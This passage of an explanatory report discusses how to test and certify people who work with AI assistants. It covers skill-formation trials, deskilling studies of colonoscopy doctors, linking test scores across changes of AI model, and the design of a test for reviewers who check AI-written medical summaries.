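A developer can require both kinds of evidence, such as a joint score of at least 90 per cent and a hit rate of at least 50 per cent on the assistant's mistakes. Hana would meet that standard and Peter wouldn't. The certificate would be more reliable if the test included more mistakes. With ten mistakes, an overseer who catches only 30 per cent on average would have a 15 per cent chance of reaching the required hit rate by luck. With 40, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

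## Does an assisted score predict performance without the AI, or with another one?

The invoice company will rely on its test results long after the test, and the assistant may not stay the same. Suppose the assistant gives everyone the same answers to the twenty tasks, 14 right and 6 wrong. Daniel sends them all in, while Ruth corrects four of the six mistakes and leaves the right answers alone. Their results in other conditions might look like this:

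| Condition | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| The test, with the assistant | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| No AI at all | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| A new assistant that gets 19 right | 19 of 20 | 19 or 20 of 20 |
| Only the tasks that the present assistant gets wrong | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Daniel's score of 14 is too high as a forecast of his work without AI, too low as a forecast of his work with the new assistant, and no guide at all to what happens when the present assistant is wrong. He might even do better on those six tasks with no assistant, because he would at least have to try them. (An outage counts as having no AI, since everyone notices it. A wrong answer that looks right is a different problem.)

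The company needs different evidence for each prediction. To predict work without the AI, it needs unaided scores from people who have been using the AI. To predict work with a new assistant, it needs scores from the same people with each assistant. To predict what happens when the assistant fails, it needs tasks it knows the assistant gets wrong, mixed with enough ordinary tasks that people don't become unusually suspicious.

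### After the AI is taken away

Several trials have measured people with AI and then without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They randomly assigned whole mathematics classes to practise with books and notes only, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of it that had the solutions and gave hints instead of answers. The students then took an exam on very similar problems, with no AI, books or notes. Adding the estimated effects of each chatbot to the average for the classes without AI gives these percentages of the available marks:

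| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot lowered exam marks by about a sixth. The version that gave hints did no detectable harm, but students' practice marks with it were twice their exam marks. So an assisted score can badly overstate what people can do alone even when the AI hasn't harmed their learning. Both chatbots narrowed the gaps between students during practice, but the gaps in the exam were no narrower than usual.

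*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller randomised trial with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone with the assistant finished the second program, compared with 22 of the 26 people without it. But the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken straight afterwards without AI. That is about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives 17.

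Some of the programmers produced similar work but had learned very different amounts. Four had the assistant write all their code, and they averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the exact figures mean little. The quiz included no code-writing, so it doesn't measure how well anyone would have programmed alone.

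Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect on learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use AI. AI access raised the average score from 56 to 63 per cent on an unaided test straight afterwards, and from about 50 to 55 per cent on a second unaided test a week later. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which might account for up to a third of the immediate gain.

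Even in a trial where AI helped people learn, the assisted essay scores could mislead. Students who had the AI do the work for them had an advantage of 0.54 standard deviations when writing with it, but only 0.02 when writing without it a week later. Students who mainly used AI to explain things had almost no advantage at first (0.05) and a larger but imprecise one later (0.22). A teacher who judged by the assisted essays would have favored the students whose advantage didn't last. Students chose how to use the AI, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial, so other differences between them may explain part of the contrast.

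Other experiments have had mixed results. In a randomised study of 274 people, Pardos and Bhandari (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 2024) found that mathematics hints written by ChatGPT led to more learning than no help. Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations.

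Some results are negative. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after working with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) puts the loss at about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan also reports a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

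How people use the AI probably explains much of this variation, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of chatbot, so their results are good evidence that giving hints instead of answers protects learning. But none of the trials Fan reviewed randomly assigned how much thinking people did for themselves. People who ask for explanations may be keener or more able than those who ask for answers.

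### Getting an honest unaided score

Unaided scores are useful only if people work unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, run online, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. About 25 per cent did in the next pilot, despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Supervised and unsupervised scores can move in opposite directions. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. A school that saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving. The study did not randomly assign students to use ChatGPT, so other changes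 may have contributed. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science, but that is still a guess.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from an unsupervised practice site to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that qualifying rounds for these contests admit people who use AI to help them practise and exclude those who have it do the practice for them, although both groups can produce the same work while they have AI. This evidence is also observational, and people who enter such contests may differ from others in ways the practice records don't show.

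*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study of logic puzzles in which people could ask an AI for help during the middle part of the session. Those who asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute afterward without the AI, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. People who struggled may have been more likely to ask, so this difference doesn't show that the help slowed them down. But those who asked were also slower alone than they had been with the AI, so a tester who expected their assisted speed to last would have been wrong.

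### Doctors who already had the skill

The students and programmers in these trials were learning something new, but experienced workers might lose a skill they already have. If so, even an unaided score from before they began using AI would be out of date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to find polyps in the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

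The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

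This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes, longer trends or other differences between the patients could still explain the fall.

A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The figures are the percentages of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

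| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of these doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely for them, but the Polish interval reaches 0.89, so the two studies' results could be consistent.

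The doctors' access to AI also differed. The Polish doctors still had it on other days, and may have looked less carefully on the days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The two studies don't settle whether experienced doctors lose skill, so a hospital that wants to know how its doctors manage without AI should test them regularly without it.

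### Questions about one's own work

A full unaided test takes time, so some testers ask candidates about the work they have just done with AI. In Peh and colleagues' test, candidates submit their work and can no longer change it. They then lose access to the AI and answer short questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes the candidate's own work, even if that work is wrong, because the marker has already accounted for the mistake. The test therefore scores submitting a wrong figure separately from not knowing which figure one submitted.

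The method has a precedent in programming courses. Peh and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Lehtinen and colleagues asked students about code they had written and submitted. About a third struggled to explain it, including many whose code had passed every test. ChatGPT hadn't been released yet, so even without a chatbot's help, students could evidently produce working code they didn't understand. A candidate who can't explain a memo hasn't necessarily copied it from an AI, but an employer still has reason to worry, because someone who doesn't understand a memo can't correct it or answer a client's questions about it.

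Good answers prove less than they may seem to. Suppose Daniel reads the assistant's memo carefully before sending it. The company could ask him any of these questions with the assistant switched off:

- **How much did the supplier overcharge, according to your memo?** He only has to remember what he read.
- **Why does the memo use a different price list from June?** He has to understand the reasoning, but the memo may have explained it.
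- **What would change if the new price list had started in August?** He has to apply the reasoning to facts that the memo doesn't contain.
- **Here are another supplier's contract and invoices. Did this supplier overcharge?** He has to do the whole job.

He might answer the first two perfectly and fail the last. Peh and colleagues accept this limit and say their questions check understanding of a particular piece of work, not lasting learning. Shen and Tamkin's quiz went further, because it covered the ideas behind the Trio library rather than each person's own program. But someone could understand those ideas and be unable to write a program with them.

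The questions can also miss people who do have the skill. Ruth might check invoices very well but write slow, clumsy answers under time pressure. Peh and colleagues warn that their questions may favour fluent readers and writers, and they have not yet studied whether this makes the test unfair. Candidates who know the questions in advance can ask the AI to explain its memo before they submit it. That might teach them something, but it could also give them answers to memorise.

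### When the same AI is wrong

In Bastani and colleagues' trial, the ordinary chatbot was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Its accuracy varied widely between problems, so the researchers could estimate how its mistakes affected students' results. A straight line fitted to the data predicts that access to the chatbot would raise practice marks by about 36 percentage points on a problem it always got right, and lower them by about 9 points on a problem where it always made an error of reasoning. Although these are only predictions, they show that the average gain of 14 points is a poor guide to how students perform when the AI is wrong.

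Students were no better at catching the chatbot's arithmetic errors than its errors of reasoning, although they knew arithmetic fairly well. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that many students copied the answers. The errors of reasoning didn't measurably lower marks on the matching exam problems, so the chatbot probably harmed learning by doing the students' work for them rather than by teaching them wrong methods.

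Unaided tests give some idea of who could catch an AI's mistakes, but not who would. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the groups with and without an AI assistant differed most on questions about finding faults in code. People without the assistant had met more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own. Someone who doesn't know how to find faults is unlikely to spot a subtle one in an AI's code, but someone who does may still accept the code without looking, as knowledgeable overseers sometimes do. To learn who would catch mistakes, a tester has to observe people working with an AI that makes them.

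### A better AI changes the order as well as the scores

Let *a* be the share of answers that the AI gets right. Let *k* be the share of its right answers that a person keeps, and *h* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The assisted score is then

$$S = ak + (1 - a)h$$

If a better AI raises *a* and the person behaves as before, the score changes by *k* − *h* times the increase. Daniel keeps all the AI's correct answers and corrects none of its mistakes, so *k* − *h* is 1 and his score rises by the full increase. Ruth also keeps all the correct answers but corrects two thirds of the mistakes, so her score rises by only a third of it. With an assistant that gets 19 of the 20 tasks right, her lead over Daniel shrinks from four tasks to less than one.

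If Ruth also overruled some right answers, a better assistant could put her behind Daniel, as it put Hana behind Peter. A new AI may also make different kinds of mistakes. Someone who is good at spotting wrong sums loses that advantage if the new AI gets sums right but misreads scanned contracts. And if the new AI asks for missing information unprompted, skill in writing complete requests will matter less.

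In Riedl and Weidmann's model, a given AI adds the same amount to everyone's ability, so changing the AI doesn't change how people rank. But Riedl and Weidmann also found that people given one-way advice differed in how much they deferred to it, which is a reason to doubt that the ranking would stay the same.

### Linking scores from two AI models

Suppose the company tests one group of applicants in spring with an old assistant and another in autumn with a new one, and the average score rises from 60 to 75 per cent. The autumn applicants may be better, or the new assistant may be. Testing programmes usually answer this kind of question with common tasks, also called anchor items, which appear in both versions of a test. If a task is equally hard in both versions, a difference between the two groups' scores on it reflects a difference in their ability.

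A change of AI breaks that condition, because a new assistant can make a task easier even if its wording stays the same. If each group does the common tasks with its own assistant, the company cannot separate the effect of the assistant from the difference between the groups. The autumn group therefore has to do some of those tasks with the old assistant. If it averages 62 per cent on them, against 60 for the spring group, the people are about 2 points better and the assistant accounts for the other 13 points. The company must plan for this in advance, since the developer may withdraw the old model.

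Peh and colleagues propose common tasks for their own test but haven't yet tried them. They would also drop tasks that the new AI can do alone, so the tasks left to serve as the link would be the ones the new AI affects least. A link based only on those tasks would probably understate how much easier the rest of the test had become.

To see whether changing the assistant changes how people rank, the company can test the same people with both assistants on matched versions of the test, with half starting with the old assistant and half with the new. It should also test some people twice with the same assistant, because scores vary a little from day to day. If scores correlate at 0.8 when the assistant stays the same and 0.78 when it changes, the change has hardly affected the ranking. If the second correlation is 0.4, the company could still calculate that a 60 with the old assistant corresponds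 on average to a 75 with the new one, but that conversion would be badly wrong for many people.

Sometimes the scores can't be converted. If the new assistant does almost every task perfectly and people don't change its answers, everyone who scored between 50 and 90 with the old one may now score between 97 and 100. No formula can recover their old differences from the new scores. The company would need new tasks that the assistant can't do alone, and it would have to find out again what those tasks measure.

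## Which test design supports which claim?

The invoice company could switch the assistant off, give every applicant the same one, or let applicants bring their own. It could also set two tests, or read the record of what each applicant asked the AI. A good result supports a different conclusion in each case:

| Format | What a good result supports | What it leaves open | Main cost | Main way it fails |
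|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test without AI | The person can do these tasks alone | How they work with an AI | Rooms and supervisors | It leaves out work that people now do with AI |
| Same fixed assistant for everyone | The person can do these tasks with this assistant | How they would do with another one, or none | Running one version and rechecking the tasks | The assistant does the task, or some candidates already know it well |
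| Candidate's own tools | This person, with these tools, can produce this work | How much the person contributed | Little to run, a lot to interpret | A better tool looks like a better candidate |
| Paired tests with and without AI | How much AI access changes a group's results | One person's gain, unless the tests are long | Twice the testing time, and two matched sets of tasks | Practice or unequal sets look like an effect of the AI |
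| Second task that checks the first | The person can show the same skill in two ways | Why the results differ, if they do | Marking time, especially for interviews | The second task tests something else |
| Record of AI use | What the person asked, shared and received | What they thought, or did elsewhere | Marking, storage and protecting privacy | Markers reward visible activity |

### One assistant or many

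Letting people use their own tools comes closest to some real jobs, but it makes access unequal. Suppose Daniel pays for an agent that gets 19 of the 20 tasks right, while Ruth uses a free chatbot that gets 11. He scores 19 by pasting the agent's answers, and she scores 17 by correcting six of the chatbot's nine mistakes. That comparison may suit a client who hires freelancers with their own software, but it would lead an employer that supplies the software to choose the wrong person.

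Gui proposes giving everyone the same assistant, with the same version, instructions and time limit, and deciding in advance what the assistant may do. In one sample task, candidates write an argument from two academic texts. The assistant can explain words, summarise paragraphs and point out incoherent passages, but it can't write the argument. Candidates also have to find two factual errors in an AI-written summary. Gui presents this task as an illustration and hasn't validated it. Two errors would be too few to judge how well someone finds them, since a person who catches half of such errors has a one in four chance of finding both.

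Equal access doesn't make people equally familiar with the tool. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, warn that skill with AI can become a hidden requirement when a test is meant to measure something else, as when students use a chatbot to investigate a science question. A practice session should help. To check whether it was enough, the tester can compare the assisted scores of new and regular users who do equally well without the assistant.

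Test designers also disagree about how tightly to control the assistant. Lorié and Dadey want it to reply consistently, draw only on approved material and keep no memory of the conversation. They also suggest having experienced AI users try to extract hints from it before students use it. Peh and colleagues fix the assistant's version but mostly leave its answers unaltered, so that candidates encounter its real mistakes. Tight control suits a science test in which the assistant only supplies facts, but it would spoil a test of how well people handle an ordinary assistant.

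### Checking one task with another

Roe, Perkins and Giray (2025), in *Assessment Twins*, propose pairing a task that AI could do with one that tests the same learning outcome in another way, such as an essay with an oral defence. Students do both within a short time, and examiners link the two marking schemes. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of staff time, may be unfair to some students and still needs testing. Interviewing 86 students for 20 minutes each would take about 29 hours, and a nervous speaker might defend an honest essay badly. TaxProf Blog recommended a later version to law teachers in *An Interesting Approach to Solving the AI Misuse Conundrum Regarding Take-Home Projects* (2026).

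An economics course with 86 students at Brown University became a well-known case of checking one exam against another, though nobody had planned the comparison. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano set a take-home midterm that he trusted students to complete without books or other help, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the published scores of the other 59, who averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final.

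The fall in the average could have had innocent causes, such as a harder exam or more anxious students. But midterm scores predicted almost nothing about final scores, with a correlation of only 0.06. When Topaz and Bahl modelled the innocent explanations, they got correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Widespread use of AI would explain the low correlation, but so would a final on substantially different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that it's impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right or who cheated.

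Serrano concluded that at least 50 students used AI. Part of his evidence was that many papers proved one result by the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced when he gave it his questions. This makes it likely that some students used AI, but it doesn't establish how many.

A large drop is even weaker evidence about an individual student. Topaz and Bahl cite earlier research in which people's supervised and unsupervised scores correlated at 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation means about one in five people who score in the top quarter on one test will score in the bottom half on the other. Such a drop is a reason for an examiner to talk to the student, but it doesn't justify punishment.

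Serrano had said in advance that he would cancel the midterm unless the two sets of marks roughly matched. When they didn't, students who had done the midterm honestly lost their marks along with everyone else. A teacher who plans a pair of assessments can apply the rule to each student separately, for example by counting an essay only if the student can explain its main steps.

### What a chat log can show

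A chat log records what a candidate gave the AI, what they asked and what it answered. Some of this is direct evidence of what the candidate did. If the rules forbid sending patients' names to an outside tool and the log shows that the candidate sent one, the marker doesn't have to guess what the candidate was thinking. Peh and colleagues use their logs for checks of this kind, such as which tool received which data.

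To measure judgement from a log, a marker must also infer it from the recorded activity. Gao and colleagues describe a scoring scheme with eleven indicators, including how many prompts students write, whether they refine them and whether they evaluate the AI's answers critically. Suppose Ruth sends one prompt, finds the outdated price list by reading the contract on paper and corrects the memo by hand, while Daniel asks "Are you sure?" six times and accepts the last reply. A marker who counted prompts and follow-ups would rank Daniel higher.

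Gui therefore treats logs as evidence that needs its own validation, not as ready-made scores. A tester could check whether two markers agree about the same log, and ask some candidates to think aloud to see whether the log reflects their reasoning. The most useful check would be whether log scores help predict who catches errors in a later task, after controlling for the quality of the finished work. The tester should repeat that check after telling candidates how logs are scored, because candidates can learn to add "please check the sources" to a prompt. Even a validated log will miss what a candidate does on a phone or on paper.

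A log may also show who wrote each sentence without showing who made the judgements. Ruth could tell the assistant which price list applied and have it write the whole memo. Daniel could reword the assistant's memo and count as its author. Peh and colleagues therefore give identical work the same mark, however the candidate produced it. They argue that deducting marks for AI drafting would reward rewriting instead of judgement.

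That is a good rule for a test of office work, but in a writing course the teacher may want to assess the sentences themselves. The teacher then needs students to write under supervision, because AI-text detectors are not reliable enough to establish whether a student wrote the text. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. A 2026 comparison they cite found that false alarms were rare, but its researchers still advised against relying on a detector alone for important decisions.

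### Tests in use and in preparation

Some universities are giving up exams they can't supervise. At Princeton, scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to Topaz and Bahl. Others set rules for each assignment. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* lists five levels of AI use, from none to extensive use with marks for the process. Academica's *Assessment must be redesigned, not just regulated, in the age of AI* summarises an objection from Corbin, Dawson and Liu, who think "traffic light" rules and students' declarations are not enough. They want tasks that let teachers observe learning, such as writing in class. Their objection also applies to Northeastern's middle levels, since a teacher can't easily tell whether a student who is allowed to use AI for planning also used it for writing.

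Employers have less published evidence. Commercial coding tests now let applicants use an AI assistant, but Peh and colleagues found no published validation of any of them. However, early scores on Hume's hiring test at Anthropic matched the quality of applicants' past work.

Peh and colleagues' commercial test, the SIAA Standard, covers six areas, including control of AI agents, data safety and the reliability of the finished work. In trials with simulated candidates, a candidate who made a single careless mistake failed the whole test when each area had one question, but using two shorter questions per area averaged the mistake out. So far they have evidence only for the scoring and the pass standard, and all of it comes from simulation. They still have to compare their automated marker with human markers, and candidates' results with supervisors' opinions of the candidates' real work.

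Lorié and Dadey reported in February 2026 that no large-scale state test in American schools directly measured knowledge of AI or skill with it. The largest planned test is part of PISA 2029, the next round of the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run it, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part.

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of a plan for an assessment of media and AI literacy. Students will work on a simulated computer. In the sample task, they play journalists who check a news story by searching other websites, which will probably be simulated too. They might then use a simulated AI to make a picture or improve a caption for a social media post. Other tasks are short questions, such as whether a student would use a chatbot in a given situation. Vargas-Madriz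 and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not match what students would do, so they plan longer tasks as well.

The simulation should give students in every country similar conditions. Good results would support claims about how well a country's students judge online material, but would be weaker evidence of how they handle a real chatbot's mistakes. The plan is still preliminary, and support for either claim will depend on trials with students.

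### Certifying a reviewer of medical summaries

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to summarise patients' stays for their family doctors. A second AI, the checker, compares each summary with the patient's record and reports possible errors. A hospital doctor now signs every summary. The hospital wants trained reviewers to approve them instead, and must decide whether Leila, a nurse, is good enough to be one.

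Most of the design follows from that decision. If the checker breaks down, the hospital will stop approving summaries until it works again, so it doesn't need to know how Leila does without it. The main danger is a serious error that both AIs miss, so the test has to include many of these. The hospital fixes the version of each AI, gives candidates a day's practice with the checker and sets 400 summaries over ten working days:

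| | Checker approves | Checker reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| Summary has a serious error | 40 | 20 |
| Summary has no serious error | 320 | 20 |

To pass, a candidate must find at least 28 of the 40 errors the checker misses and reject no more than one in ten of the sound summaries. Someone who always follows the checker gets 85 per cent of the verdicts right but finds none of the 40. Someone who rejects every summary finds all 40 but fails because they also reject all the sound ones. A candidate who catches half of these errors on average has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding at least 28, while one who catches 80 per cent has about a 96 per cent chance.

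Real errors take a long time to collect. If one summary in 50 contains a serious error that the checker misses, 1,000 summaries will yield about 20. Finding them will take two doctors about 330 hours in total if each spends ten minutes on every summary. The hospital can create the other 20 by altering sound summaries and keeping the alterations that the checker misses. For their checking tasks, Peh and colleagues either add a statement that the source doesn't support or leave out something relevant.

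The hospital can then look for weaknesses in the order of Kane's chain, starting with scoring. Leila should get credit only if she identifies the actual error, since she might reject a faulty summary for a bad reason. The hospital needs evidence that doctors working separately agree about which errors are serious and that markers agree about which ones a candidate found. If the doctors disagreed about 15 of the 40, Leila might pass on one doctor's list and fail on another's, so her score would not support any claim about her.

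Generalisation means that she would do about as well on other summaries of the same kind. To test this, the hospital can give a group of candidates a second set of 400 summaries from the same wards, with new reports from the checker. If a third of those who passed the first set failed the second, one pass would be too little evidence to certify anyone.

The explanation inference, which Chapelle and colleagues added, is that candidates pass because they can judge a summary against a medical record. The hospital should test the AI floor by having someone with no medical training ask the checker to look again at every summary. If that person found 30 of the 40 errors with few false alarms, a pass would not be evidence of medical judgement. The hospital could then have the checker look twice automatically.

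To support extrapolation, the hospital has to show that people catch errors at work as well as they do in the test, where errors are more common and half of the important ones are artificial. It should first compare how often candidates catch real and artificial errors. A candidate who found 18 of the 20 artificial errors but only 10 of the 20 real ones would pass, despite missing half of the kind that occurs at work. Later, the hospital can mix test summaries into reviewers' ordinary work, making sure that none reaches a family doctor. The claim would fail if people who caught 80 per cent of the errors in the test caught only 40 per cent at work.

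To decide whether reviewers can approve summaries alone, the hospital has to compare them with the doctors they would replace. If those doctors found 22 of the 40 errors on average on the same test, a pass mark of 28 would probably make patients safer. If they averaged 38, a reviewer who found 28 would miss 12 errors where a doctor would miss two. The hospital should then not let Leila approve summaries alone, even if her score of 28 measured her skill perfectly.

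Woodworth and colleagues recommend writing down "stop rules" in advance, which are conditions under which a result no longer supports its intended interpretation. One stop rule for Leila's certificate would be a new version of either AI, because the errors that both AIs miss might no longer be the kind she has shown she can find.
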